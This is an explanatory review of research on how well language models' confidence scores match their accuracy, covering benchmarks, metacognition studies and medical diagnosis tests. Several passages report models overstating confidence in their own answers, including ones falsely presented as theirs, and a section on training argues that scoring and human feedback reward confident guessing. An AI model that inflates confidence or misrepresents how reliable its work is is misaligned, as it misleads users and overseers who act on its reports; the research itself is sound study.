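People often have to act on a language model's answer without testing it first, so they need to know how likely it is to be right. Language models don't automatically attach a confidence score to an answer. Researchers obtain one in three main ways, which measure different things.

### Token probabilities, agreement and stated confidence

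A model computes a probability for every token it writes. In a multiple-choice test the answer may be a single token, such as "C", and researchers can divide its probability by the total for all the permitted letters. For longer answers, *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses averages over the tokens. One is mean token entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. These numbers measure the model's certainty about its wording, which is only indirectly related to whether the answer is true.

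The probability a model assigns to its answer is even less informative about correctness when the model writes out its reasoning first. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) points out that once a model has written that the answer should be C, that text strongly biases the probability of the final "C", which then mostly measures whether the model is consistent with its own reasoning. Some companies also withhold the probabilities or reveal only a few. For GPT-4o, OpenAI supplied them for only the five most probable tokens at each step.

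Another way is to ask the same question several times, with the choice of tokens left partly to chance, and see how far the answers agree. Semantic entropy, one measure of this, first groups answers that mean the same thing, so "Chicago" and "The city is Chicago" count as one. It then computes

H = −Σₘ P(m) × log P(m)

where P(m) is the share of answers with meaning m. Ten identical answers give 0, eight Chicagos and two Torontos give 0.50, and ten different cities give 2.30.

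Researchers can also reword the question. In an example from Bao and colleagues, the small model Qwen3-8B solved an algebra problem as originally written. They then gave it seven versions with the same meaning, including one laid out as a dialogue and one in Chinese. It chose the right option twice, chose the same wrong option three times, and gave no usable answer twice. Of the 21 pairs of answers, 4 agreed, for a consistency of 0.19.

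Agreement among repeated answers measures how stable an answer is, and a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it every time. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 100 trivia questions and then collected three more answers to each. All three agreed with the original answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other model's eight.

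The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This works with any model and takes only one query. In the trivia test, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than agreement did, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94 against 0.77 and 0.79. But the comparison is rough, because there were only 17 errors in all and agreement with three further answers can take only four values. Michael and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probabilities for GPT-4o and two Llama models. Stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE in most cases, though the models' written reasoning had affected the token probabilities.

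The confidence a model states also depends on how someone asks for it. When Meyer and colleagues asked again about the same answers in different but equivalent words, the scores moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average. Between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8, which would have changed what a user did with them. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in one presented as the user's. For some wrong answers, this change raised confidence from close to zero to as high as 60%. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) gives the choice of method as a possible reason why studies of model confidence disagree.

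### The hard-easy effect

Michael and colleagues asked 11 language models to answer six sets of questions and state their confidence. They preregistered the study, committing to their analyses in advance so that they couldn't quietly choose the most striking ones later. On average, the models were overconfident by nine percentage points, stating 88% confidence but answering correctly 79% of the time.

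The average conceals large differences between easy and hard questions. GPT-4o's results on four of the sets show the pattern:

| Questions | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science (SciQ) | 97% | 92% | −5 points |
| SAT reading passages | 93% | 79% | −14 points |
| True-or-false trivia (BoolQ) | 85% | 93% | +8 points |
| Law school logic problems (LSAT) | 36% | 86% | +50 points |

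GPT-4o's accuracy was 61 points lower on the logic problems than on the science questions, but its confidence was only six points lower. Psychologists documented the same pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

The effect appears whenever confidence responds to difficulty less than accuracy does, and it doesn't require vanity or any other motive. Suppose a model gives every answer a score of 0.79 and gets 79% right. Its confidence matches its accuracy overall, but it is overconfident on hard sets of questions and underconfident on easy ones. The nine-point average therefore depends partly on which questions the researchers chose, as Michael and colleagues acknowledge. The same models could have looked well calibrated or even underconfident on an easier mix, so a user needs to know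 how a model performs on questions as hard as their own.

The difficulty of a problem also varies from model to model. Claude Sonnet 3.7 got 42% of the logic problems right, but its mean confidence was 81%. DeepSeek-R1 got 95% right, so its confidence of nearly 100% was only slightly too high.

In one of the six sets, Michael and colleagues gave the model an answer to each question, told it that the answer was its own, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. About half of the answers were deliberately false. Across all the answers, OpenAI's o3 had a mean confidence of 54%, close to the 52% that were right, but Claude Sonnet 4 had a mean confidence of 96%. Asking a model to check its earlier work may therefore help very little, depending on the model.

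### Predicting an age at death

Comparing question sets can't isolate the effect of difficulty, because the sets also differ in subject and format. Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval to isolate it. In a typical question, the model must guess the age at death of an American man who has lived to at least 25, and give the probability that its guess is within five years of the truth. Other versions change the person's sex, the minimum age, or the margin, which is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

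The US Social Security Administration publishes life tables that list the chance of dying at each age, so the researchers could work out how likely each guess was to be right. For a guess k and a margin of r years, the probability is

P(right) = Σ Sᵢ × qᵢ, for ages i from k − r to k + r

where Sᵢ is the chance that the person lives to age i and qᵢ is the chance of dying at that age after reaching it. Suppose, to use invented figures, that anyone aged 100 or over has a 35% chance of dying at each age. A person who has just turned 100 dies at that age with probability 0.35, at 101 with probability 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.23, and at 102 with probability 0.65² × 0.35 = 0.15. A guess of 101 with a margin of one year is right with probability 0.73, and a calibrated model should say so.

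Most calibration tests need many answers because each answer is either right or wrong. LifeEval instead compares each stated probability with a known one. The tables also give the chance that the best possible guess is right, which shows how hard each question is. That chance averages 57%, so even a perfect model would have to express a lot of doubt.

With a margin of one year, the models' mean confidence was 34.2%, but their guesses had only a 9.6% chance of being right. With a margin of 20 years, their mean confidence was 80.5%, and their guesses had a 92.0% chance of being right. This is the hard-easy effect again, on questions that differ only in difficulty.

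The five models sold as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did much better than the six chat models, with a mean ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150. Their guesses were hardly better, with an average chance of success of 54.2% against 52.8%, so nearly all of the difference came from how well they judged those guesses. Claude Haiku 3, a small chat model, stated about 80% on average and barely adjusted its confidence for difficulty, so its overconfidence rose by almost exactly one point for each point the best possible chance of success fell. Chat models gave multiples of 5% in 91% of their answers, compared with 61% for reasoning models.

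Some of the models may have memorized the life tables. Michael and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to look for signs of this in the models' written reasoning. It found strong evidence in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in 50% of those from o3. After the researchers removed every answer with any sign of memorization, each of these three models had 45 answers or fewer left, too few to support much of a conclusion. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o are a better comparison because they kept nearly all of their answers. On those answers, Claude Sonnet 3.7, the reasoning model, had an ECE of 0.037, and GPT-4o, the chat model, had an ECE of 0.084. This suggests that memorization doesn't explain all of the reasoning model's advantage, although the two models differ in more than their use of reasoning.

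### ConfidenceBench and the calibrated guesser

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 newer models on 200 multiple-choice questions. They kept the questions private so that no model could have trained on them. There are 50 questions of each of four types: spatial puzzles, exact calculations, recall of a particular word in a well-known text, and facts that a model should have no means of knowing, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Each model answered the whole set three times.

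The benchmark ranks models by Brier score and compares them with a program that picks one of the four options at random and honestly states 25%. The program is right a quarter of the time, so its expected score is

0.25 × (0.25 − 1)² + 0.75 × (0.25 − 0)² = 0.1875

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, though Gemini got 83% of answers right and Claude 76%. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, although it is newer than several models that beat it.

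A well-calibrated model can still do worse than a random guesser, which gets a low Brier score because it is usually wrong and states low confidence. A model that is right 60% of the time and states 0.60 for every answer is perfectly calibrated, yet its Brier score is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. A fairer comparison is with a program that has the model's own accuracy and always states that accuracy as its confidence. Four of the five models did about as well as this program or better. Only Flash-Lite did much worse. It was right 55% of the time, and a constant confidence of 0.55 would have given it a Brier score of about 0.25.

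The human comparison used one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. The volunteer got 70.5% right, with a Brier score of 0.105 and a lower ECE than any model. The two best models beat the volunteer's Brier score by 0.002, which is less than their own scores varied between runs. The result doesn't show how well people in general are calibrated, or whether the best models are better.

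On the "unknowable" questions, the better models usually stated 25% confidence, as they should when guessing, but they were right considerably more often than that. The options may have contained clues that the first author, who wrote all the questions, didn't notice. Outsiders can't check this because the questions are private.

Reasoning seems to help here too. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran the same model, GPT-5, at three levels of reasoning effort. Its score improved from 0.141 at the low setting to 0.117 at the standard one, a modest gain compared with the variation between runs. The high setting scored 0.121, so there was no further gain.

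### A model's own ability or a question's difficulty

A model could do fairly well on all these tests without using any information specific to itself. If it can identify which questions are hard for language models in general, it can lower its confidence on those questions, which it would also get wrong more often. Its confidence scores would still be useful to someone who relies on that model alone, but much less useful to someone choosing between two models or using a second model to check the first.

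Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, investigated whether a model can assess its own ability on a particular question, without attempting it, better than shared signs of difficulty would allow. They call this "individuated" metacognition, where metacognition means thinking about one's own thinking. They asked 20 models for yes-or-no predictions, such as whether they could answer a question without seeing its accompanying passage, and then tested whether they could. The questions came from six benchmarks in factual knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming.

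The main test compares two models at a time. If model A predicts that it can answer a question and model B predicts that it can't, A should do better on that question. Moran and Whiting measured this with a rank correlation that is 1 if the more confident model always does better and 0 if there is no connection. The average was 0.037 on a general-knowledge benchmark and 0.025 on a set of olympiad mathematics problems. A strong model that usually predicts success and a weak one that usually predicts failure will produce a positive correlation even if neither can predict which questions it will answer well. When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar overall accuracy, the correlation on general knowledge disappeared.

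On factual questions, a single shared scale of difficulty accounted for much of the variation in the models' yes-or-no answers. The models largely agreed about which questions were harder, and differed mainly in how hard a question had to be before they said no. The scale was not an especially good predictor of how the models actually performed. On general knowledge, its correlation with performance was 0.59 over all the questions but only 0.23 on those where the models disagreed. For six of seven combinations of model and benchmark, the average of all the models' judgements predicted a model's success better than its own judgement did, even when the researchers asked that model 20 times.

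Another mathematics benchmark seemed to be an exception, because confidence predicted relative success even among equally accurate models. This link appeared mostly in pairs of one reasoning model and one other model. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often just solved it and reported the result. Moran and Whiting exclude this by definition, since they are looking for self-knowledge that doesn't depend on an attempt. Users have no reason to exclude it, because most confidence scores come with a finished answer, and users want a score based on a real attempt. The study is therefore stronger evidence about whether a model can tell in advance which questions it should take than about whether it can judge a finished answer. A yes-or-no reply also doesn't capture finer differences in confidence.

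In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) looked inside the models and found some of the private knowledge that Moran and Whiting had not found. They trained probes, like those used on Othello-GPT, to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would answer a question correctly. They trained other probes to predict the same thing from the internal activity of a different model reading the same question. On the full set of questions, these probes usually predicted about as well. But the two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe that detected one model's success would usually predict the other's too.

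When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own activity had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics. This makes sense if factual success depends on what a particular model has stored, while any model can detect the difficulty of a calculation from the problem itself. The main experiments used fairly small models, with seven to nine billion parameters.

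The two studies may both be right, because a model's internal activity can hold information that its stated judgement leaves out. Moran and Whiting found evidence of this when they built a crude program to predict the model's success from features of the question and of the model's written reasoning about its confidence, such as how often it used words like "maybe" and "stuck". On legal questions, the program had an AUROC of 0.79, while Gemini Flash's own judgement had an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

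Other tests of self-knowledge give mixed results. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-72B learned to predict the correctness of Llama3-70B's answers better than Llama3-70B did. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), models were more confident on questions about famous subjects than obscure ones. Among the obscure subjects, whether a model knew the particular fact accounted for only about 2% of the variation in its confidence.

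Two studies of models' behaviour, rather than their correctness, differ on whether a model's own statements are a better guide to what it does than other models' statements. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) finds that a model's predictions about itself match its behaviour no better than other models' predictions about themselves do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that a model's explanations of its answers help predict what it will do next, and help more than explanations from other models that gave the same answers, even stronger models. The results don't directly contradict each other, because explaining one answer is a different task from predicting behaviour in general.

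Some measures of a model's confidence also reflect general difficulty more than others. Bao and colleagues defined a mathematics problem's difficulty as the share of other models that got it wrong. Inconsistency under rewording and semantic entropy each had a correlation of more than 0.5 with difficulty, compared with about 0.25 for mean token entropy. The connection remained among problems the model had solved. If rewording a question changes a model's answer, other models will probably struggle with the question too, even if the original answer was right.

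A second model is therefore a weaker check than an independent second opinion. If both models have learned the same signs of difficulty, they will both be confident about a hard question that looks easy. Their agreement then adds little information beyond the first model's confidence.

### How training affects confidence

The main phase of training favours token probabilities that match the frequencies in the training text, so there is some reason to expect a language model to be calibrated on questions with short, familiar answers. Moran and Whiting cite *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) as evidence that large models are reasonably well calibrated in aggregate.

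Developers then put a model through further training, called post-training, to make it a helpful assistant. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer. A token's probability then depends partly on how much people liked similar answers, not only on how often such text occurs. In OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, for example, the model's token probabilities on multiple-choice exam questions were close to calibrated before post-training and noticeably less so afterwards.

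Michael and colleagues suggest that human feedback may also inflate stated confidence, since models will learn from it to sound sure if people prefer answers that sound sure. They didn't test this, because all the models in their study had already been through post-training.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues blame hallucinations on the way developers score tests. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by answering "I don't know", so developers who aim for high scores will favour models that guess. Moran and Whiting make a similar argument about training that rewards a model only when its final answer is correct.

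A penalty for wrong answers removes this incentive. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses t / (1 − t) points, then a model that is right with probability p gains on average from answering only if

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) > 0

which is the same as p > t. With t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points, and guessing pays only above 75% confidence. The scoring on *Jeopardy!* corresponds to t = 0.5.

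This argument explains why models answer when they should abstain. It doesn't fully explain why their stated confidence is too high, because a model could guess and say that it was only 10% sure. Ordinary tests don't score stated confidence. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is lowest when the stated confidence equals the true probability of being right. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 0.60 gives an expected penalty of 0.24, while stating 0.90 gives 0.33. Moran and Whiting mention recent training methods that add a term for calibrated confidence to the reward. They consider it an open question whether such methods would give a model knowledge of its own particular abilities.

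### Questions at the limit of a model's ability

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in many subjects, has measured both accuracy and stated confidence since early 2025. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* reports a root-mean-square calibration error, which is like the ECE but squares each group's gap before averaging and then takes the square root of the average. This gives large gaps more weight. In the earlier example of 100 answers with an ECE of 0.11, the root-mean-square error would be 0.12.

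When the exam first appeared, models got less than 10% right and had calibration errors above 80 percentage points. In late November 2026, the most accurate model on Scale's list got 54.8% right, with a calibration error of 39 points. The next two got 46.5% and 46.4% right, but their calibration errors were 20 and 51 points. Newer models are better calibrated on these questions than the first ones were, but higher accuracy doesn't reliably bring better calibration. Scale ranks the models by accuracy and listed no calibration error for the fourth, Claude Sonnet 5.5.

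Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the model with the 51-point error according to the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, also shared the best Brier score on ConfidenceBench. Good calibration on one set of questions evidently doesn't guarantee good calibration on a harder set. Similarly, *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.033 for GPT-5.4 on multiple-choice questions about scientific mechanisms, but ECEs between 0.16 and 0.31 for every model tested when judging whether a future advance was feasible.

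The way Scale and its partners chose the exam questions exaggerates the models' overconfidence. They accepted a question for review only if several leading models of the time had got it wrong. A model that was calibrated on expert questions in general would still look overconfident on questions chosen because similar models had failed them. This matters less for later models, which can have different weaknesses.

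The most demanding test used unsolved problems. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that by its own estimate it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two sessions, and to give a probability for each (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026). The model then worked on them until 1 September, with access to published research, while other copies of it checked its proofs. The team dropped 13 conjectures, mostly because someone had already solved them or their statements were unclear.

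For the remaining 87 problems, the model's mean stated probability was 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions. It found nine, a success rate of 0.103. The ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 0.50 every time. The team translated the solutions into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a proof, although some of the checked proofs take known geometric facts as given.

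The model had picked the problems itself, which probably made its record look worse. When it selects conjectures because its estimates are high, it will tend to include those it has overestimated most. The study can't show how it would have rated problems it expected to fail to solve.

The scores still helped somewhat to distinguish the conjectures the model solved from those it didn't, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 0.75 or higher, compared with 5 of the other 70. These figures are uncertain because there were only nine successes, and the successes weren't all independent, since one argument settled two related problems and another settled three. A mathematician could reasonably use the scores to decide which conjecture to give the model first, but not to estimate its chance of success.

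## Tests of confidence in medical diagnosis

Most tests of language models' medical confidence use exam questions, which are convenient because examiners have already written thousands of them and settled the answers. But exams leave out much of what a doctor does. They supply the relevant facts and usually a short list of options, whereas a doctor may have to start from a patient's vague complaint. Only a few tests come closer to a consultation.

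### Exam questions

Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, gave six models 2,000 multiple-choice questions each, 100 from each of 20 medical specialties. The questions came from MedMCQA, a large bank of Indian medical exam questions. After each answer, the researchers showed the model what it had written and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100. They calculated the ECE for each specialty and averaged the results.

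| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 8.9% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 11.4% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 9.6% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0.127 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini were equally accurate, but GPT-5-mini's ECE was 50% higher. Gemini 2.5 had the second-best accuracy and the second-worst ECE. Boie and colleagues describe it as overconfident, and from the table, the overconfidence appears extreme. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so a model's average confidence can't exceed its accuracy by more than its share of wrong answers. Gemini was wrong 9.6% of the time, and its ECE was 0.094. If all of this error came from overconfidence, its mean stated confidence was 99.8%, and a doctor would have seen almost the same score on every answer.

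The smallest ECEs in the table may be mostly due to chance. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 100 questions in one specialty, its answers fall evenly into four confidence groups, and about 90% are right in each. With only 25 answers per group, the observed accuracy will typically differ from the true rate by about five percentage points, so the ECE will be about 0.05. Averaging over 20 specialties doesn't remove this error, because ECE counts every gap as positive. Claude's 0.060 is therefore compatible with quite good calibration, and its lead of 0.003 over GPT-5 is too small to show that it is better calibrated.

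Calibration varied more between specialties than between models. Averaged over the six models, ECE ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Skin also had the highest accuracy and preventive medicine the lowest, which is consistent with the hard-easy effect. Boie and colleagues suggest that questions in preventive medicine may have more ambiguous answers, but they didn't control for the difficulty or style of the questions. Their advice to report calibration by specialty is still sound, because a doctor who asks about vaccination schedules needs to know how reliable the model's confidence is on such questions.

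### One confidently wrong answer in ten

Boie and colleagues also write that an ECE of 0.10 means confidently wrong recommendations in "at least one in ten decisions". This doesn't follow, because ECE measures the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy but not its direction. A model that states 88% confidence in every answer and is right 98% of the time has an ECE of 0.10, but only one in 50 of its answers is wrong.

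Part of the inference holds for a model that is overconfident at every level of confidence. If such a model's confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.10 on average, its accuracy is at most 90%, so at least one answer in ten is wrong. But these errors needn't be made with high confidence. A model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right half the time also has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.10, though none of its wrong answers has more than 60% confidence.

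Researchers have to count confidently wrong answers to find how often they occur. They choose a confidence level that users would treat as high, such as 90%, and report the share of all answers that are wrong and have confidence above that level.

### The same model under different instructions

Two studies of older models show how much the results depend on how researchers ask. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) took 655 questions from licensing exams in five specialties and had GPT-4 reword each one twice, for a total of 1,965. Twelve models had to divide 100% among each question's four options.

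The less accurate models were generally more confident. Qwen2-7B got 46% right with a mean confidence of 75.5%, and Mixtral-8×7B got 50.6% right with 84.3%. The two most accurate models were underconfident. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 74% right with a mean confidence of 69.7%, and GPT-4o got 73.8% right with 63%.

A model's confidence score did little to show whether a particular answer was right, whether the model was overconfident or underconfident on average. Across all 12 models, mean confidence was 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones. The difference was less than six points for every model, and Qwen2-7B's confidence was two points higher when it was wrong.

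In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to give one answer letter and one confidence score, without dividing their confidence among the options. On 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam, typical stated confidence ranged from 90% for one of the Llama models to 100% for GPT-3.5.

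All three studies tested GPT-4o. Its mean confidence was 63% when it had to divide 100% among the options, at least 90% or so when it gave a single number to Bentegeac and colleagues, and possibly as high as 98% in the test by Boie and colleagues. The questions also differed, and perhaps the model version did too, but accuracy varied only from 74% to 89%, so the instructions probably account for much of the difference in confidence. Having to put a number on each alternative may make a model allow for the possibility that one of them is right. A claim that GPT-4o is overconfident about medicine is therefore incomplete unless it includes how the model was asked for its confidence.

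Bentegeac and colleagues also recorded the probability that each model assigned to the letter it chose. These probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence did. For GPT-4o, the AUROC was 0.87 using the probabilities and 0.70 using stated confidence, and the other eight models showed the same pattern.

Of 1,000 answers from GPT-4o, 890 would be right and 110 wrong. A doctor who double-checked every answer below the best cut-off for stated confidence would check 384 answers and find 81 of the errors. With the best cut-off for token probability, the doctor would check 283 answers and find 96 of the errors. The researchers chose both cut-offs after seeing the results, so both methods would probably do a little worse on new questions.

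The advantage of token probabilities may also be smaller in ordinary use. These models answered with a letter immediately, so no written reasoning had biased the probabilities. GPT-4o's best cut-off rounds to 100%, so the useful information was in tiny differences between near-certain answers. Few users can see those differences. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini because the companies that make those models didn't supply the probabilities.

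### Questions about medical images

Many diagnoses depend on images, but exam questions describe the patient only in words. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested eight freely available models on visual question answering (VQA). The models were given scans and X-rays and answered questions such as which organ a scan showed or whether it contained an abnormality.

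Each model's confidence was measured mainly by asking it each question 20 times and checking how often its answers agreed. Every model was overconfident, by 19 to 34 percentage points. Qwen3-VL-32B, the most accurate, was right 65.1% of the time with a mean confidence of 95.4%. Overconfidence was worse when the models had to write their own answer than when they chose from a fixed set such as yes or no.

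Larger models were no better calibrated. Within the Qwen family, the gap was 30 points for both the smallest and largest models. Neither asking the models to reason step by step nor warning them that they would be penalized for mistakes reliably improved calibration.

A simple correction worked much better. Platt scaling takes a set of answers already marked right or wrong and fits a curve that converts each raw score c into a new one:

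new score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × c + d)))

The numbers a and d are the values that make the new scores best fit the marked answers. On questions where the models wrote their own answers, this adjustment reduced the average ECE of the mid-sized models' stated confidence from 0.419 to 0.042.

The correction curve greatly improves calibration but keeps the scores in the same order, so it can't improve discrimination. On fixed-choice questions, the agreement score for Qwen3-VL-8B had an AUROC of 0.55 before and after the correction, so a radiologist could hardly use it to tell which answers were wrong.

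To improve the order, Byun and colleagues needed information that the confidence score didn't contain. Models can answer a question about a scan from its wording alone, for example by naming the organ that such questions usually concern. The researchers therefore used a measure, h, that compares a model's answers to the original image with its answers to a slightly altered copy. A high value suggests that the model's answer has no firm basis in the image. Adding this to the formula gives

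new score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × c + b × h + d)))

where b is negative, so a confident answer with little basis in the image loses some of its score. For questions with free answers, this raised the AUROC of Qwen3-VL-8B's agreement score from 0.64 to 0.75. On fixed-choice questions the gains were inconsistent, although another measure, the gap between the model's raw scores for yes and no, did better there.

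Altering the image is a modest version of the "what if" test of understanding, and here it also improved the confidence score. The correction works about as well as it can with only 100 to 200 marked answers. The tested models had at most 38 billion parameters, so their 30-point gaps aren't good evidence about the largest commercial systems.

### Patients' questions about radiology reports

Many patients now read their radiology reports online and ask a chatbot to explain them. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with 200 reports from a Boston hospital and 2,000 questions of the kind patients ask. Three models answered each question twice, once from the report alone and once with the patient's age, sex, race and insurance. The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 10.

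The finding that attracts attention concerns the worst errors, those that contained clinically significant misinformation. The models gave 129 of these 146 errors, or 88.4%, a confidence rating of at least 8. (The paper's abstract gives a total of 131 errors, but the counts for the three models add up to 146.)

The figure means little without the rate at which the models gave such ratings to good answers, which can be calculated from the paper's other numbers. For GPT-4o mini, 16.0% of all answers were both inadequate and rated at least 8, and these made up 16.1% of the answers rated at least 8. So about 99% of its answers had a high rating. The share was nearly 100% for Grok and about 97% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. High ratings were therefore somewhat less common among the worst errors than among answers in general.

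Claude rated its confidence below 8 on ten of its 26 worst errors, compared with about 3% of all its answers, so a low rating from Claude was a real warning. But the other 16 serious errors came with the usual high rating. Across all the answers, the correlation between rating and quality was at most 0.124 for any model. The study is good evidence that these ratings were nearly useless for catching errors, but it doesn't show that the models became especially confident when they were dangerously wrong.

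The answers also show some limits of the models' understanding. Accuracy was 98.1% on questions about what a term meant but 82.3% on questions about how certain the report's diagnosis was. Giving the models personal details raised the odds of an inadequate answer by about 11%, though within the margin of error the increase could be close to zero. In one case the report found no relevant change, but a model that knew the patient was 87 described a rib fracture and called it a concern "especially at age 87". The model had applied a reasonable base rate, since fractures are common in people of that age who fall, even though the report had already answered the question.

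All three models are now old. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded their answers. Radiologists checked 1,200 of its grades and agreed with 90.5% after discussion. They had read the grader's reasons before settling their disagreements, so the check was not fully independent.

### When the Brier score and the ECE disagree

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Abou-Bakr, Saad and colleagues, 2026) reports a seemingly contradictory result from testing two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Pro 3, on a specialist's task. The test used the records of 200 patients with rare autoimmune diseases that cause blisters in the mouth, 50 patients for each of four diseases. The models received a clinical photograph, the symptoms and the medical history, but not the biopsy results that had established the diagnosis. For each patient, they had to divide 100% among the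 four diseases.

Claude was right in 92% of cases and Gemini in 86%. Claude also had a slightly better Brier score, 0.047 against 0.056, although the difference was small enough to be due to chance. But Claude's expected calibration error (ECE) was far worse, at 0.251, three times Gemini's 0.083.

The two measures can disagree because the Brier score also depends on discrimination. If all the answers in a group k have the same confidence, the Brier score splits into two parts:

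Brier = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × (confₖ − accₖ)² + Σₖ (nₖ / N) × accₖ × (1 − accₖ)

The first part is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, the same gap that ECE measures. The second part is smallest when the scores separate right answers from wrong ones so well that each group contains almost only one kind. A model's good result on the second part can offset a bad result on the first.

This is probably what happened here. Each model also labelled its confidence in every diagnosis as low, moderate or high:

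| Model | Label | Cases | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Low | 18 | 4 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Moderate | 94 | 92 | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | High | 88 | 88 | 100% |
| Gemini Pro 3 | Moderate | 72 | 52 | 72% |
| Gemini Pro 3 | High | 128 | 120 | 94% |

These counts give a value of 0.025 for Claude and 0.110 for Gemini in the second part of the formula. Abou-Bakr and colleagues report a Brier score for the chosen diagnosis alone of 0.104 for Claude and 0.109 for Gemini. Subtracting the first pair of values from the second leaves a squared calibration gap of about 0.08 for Claude and about zero for Gemini. Claude's typical gap is the square root of 0.08, or about 0.28. The calculation is rough because the models gave the labels separately from the percentages, but it fits the reported ECEs well.

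Most of Claude's expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.251 came from underconfidence. Claude was wrong in only 8% of cases, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.08 of the error. The instructions defined "moderate" confidence as 50% to 79%, but Claude was right in 98% of the cases it labelled that way.

Claude's underconfidence would be easier for a clinic to manage than Gemini's poorer separation of errors from correct diagnoses. A specialist who reviewed only the 18 cases Claude labelled low would find 14 of its 16 errors. Reviewing Gemini's 72 moderate cases would uncover 20 of its 28 errors and leave eight among the cases it labelled high. A correction such as Platt scaling could raise Claude's percentages to match its accuracy, but no correction of that kind could improve Gemini's separation. However, a user who relied on the uncorrected percentages would be worse off with Claude,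 and might order further tests for patients whose diagnosis was nearly certain.

Asking the second model to check the first would have helped less than one might expect, because both models mistook linear IgA bullous dermatosis for mucous membrane pemphigoid in the same 12 cases. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in only about two cases. The two diseases can look alike in the mouth, and neither model received the biopsy that distinguishes them.

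The test was also easier than clinical practice in one respect, because every patient had one of the four listed diseases and the models never had to rule out all four.

### Early and final diagnosis

Doctors usually draw up their own list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, called a differential diagnosis, then order tests to narrow it down. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on this process, using 29 written cases from the *MSD Manual*, a medical reference work. The models answered questions about the differential diagnosis, then about tests, the final diagnosis and treatment, receiving more information as each case went on.

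Failure rates were often above 80% for the differential diagnosis and lowest for the final diagnosis, at below 40% according to a commentary on the website Peter Attia MD. Business Standard reported that chatbots in the study "misdiagnosed medical conditions in over 80 per cent of early clinical cases".

For each question, the model had to select every option that applied. An answer counted as a failure unless it included all the correct options and no incorrect ones. A model that listed the patient's actual disease and four other reasonable possibilities, but left out a fifth, got the same failing score as one that got everything wrong.

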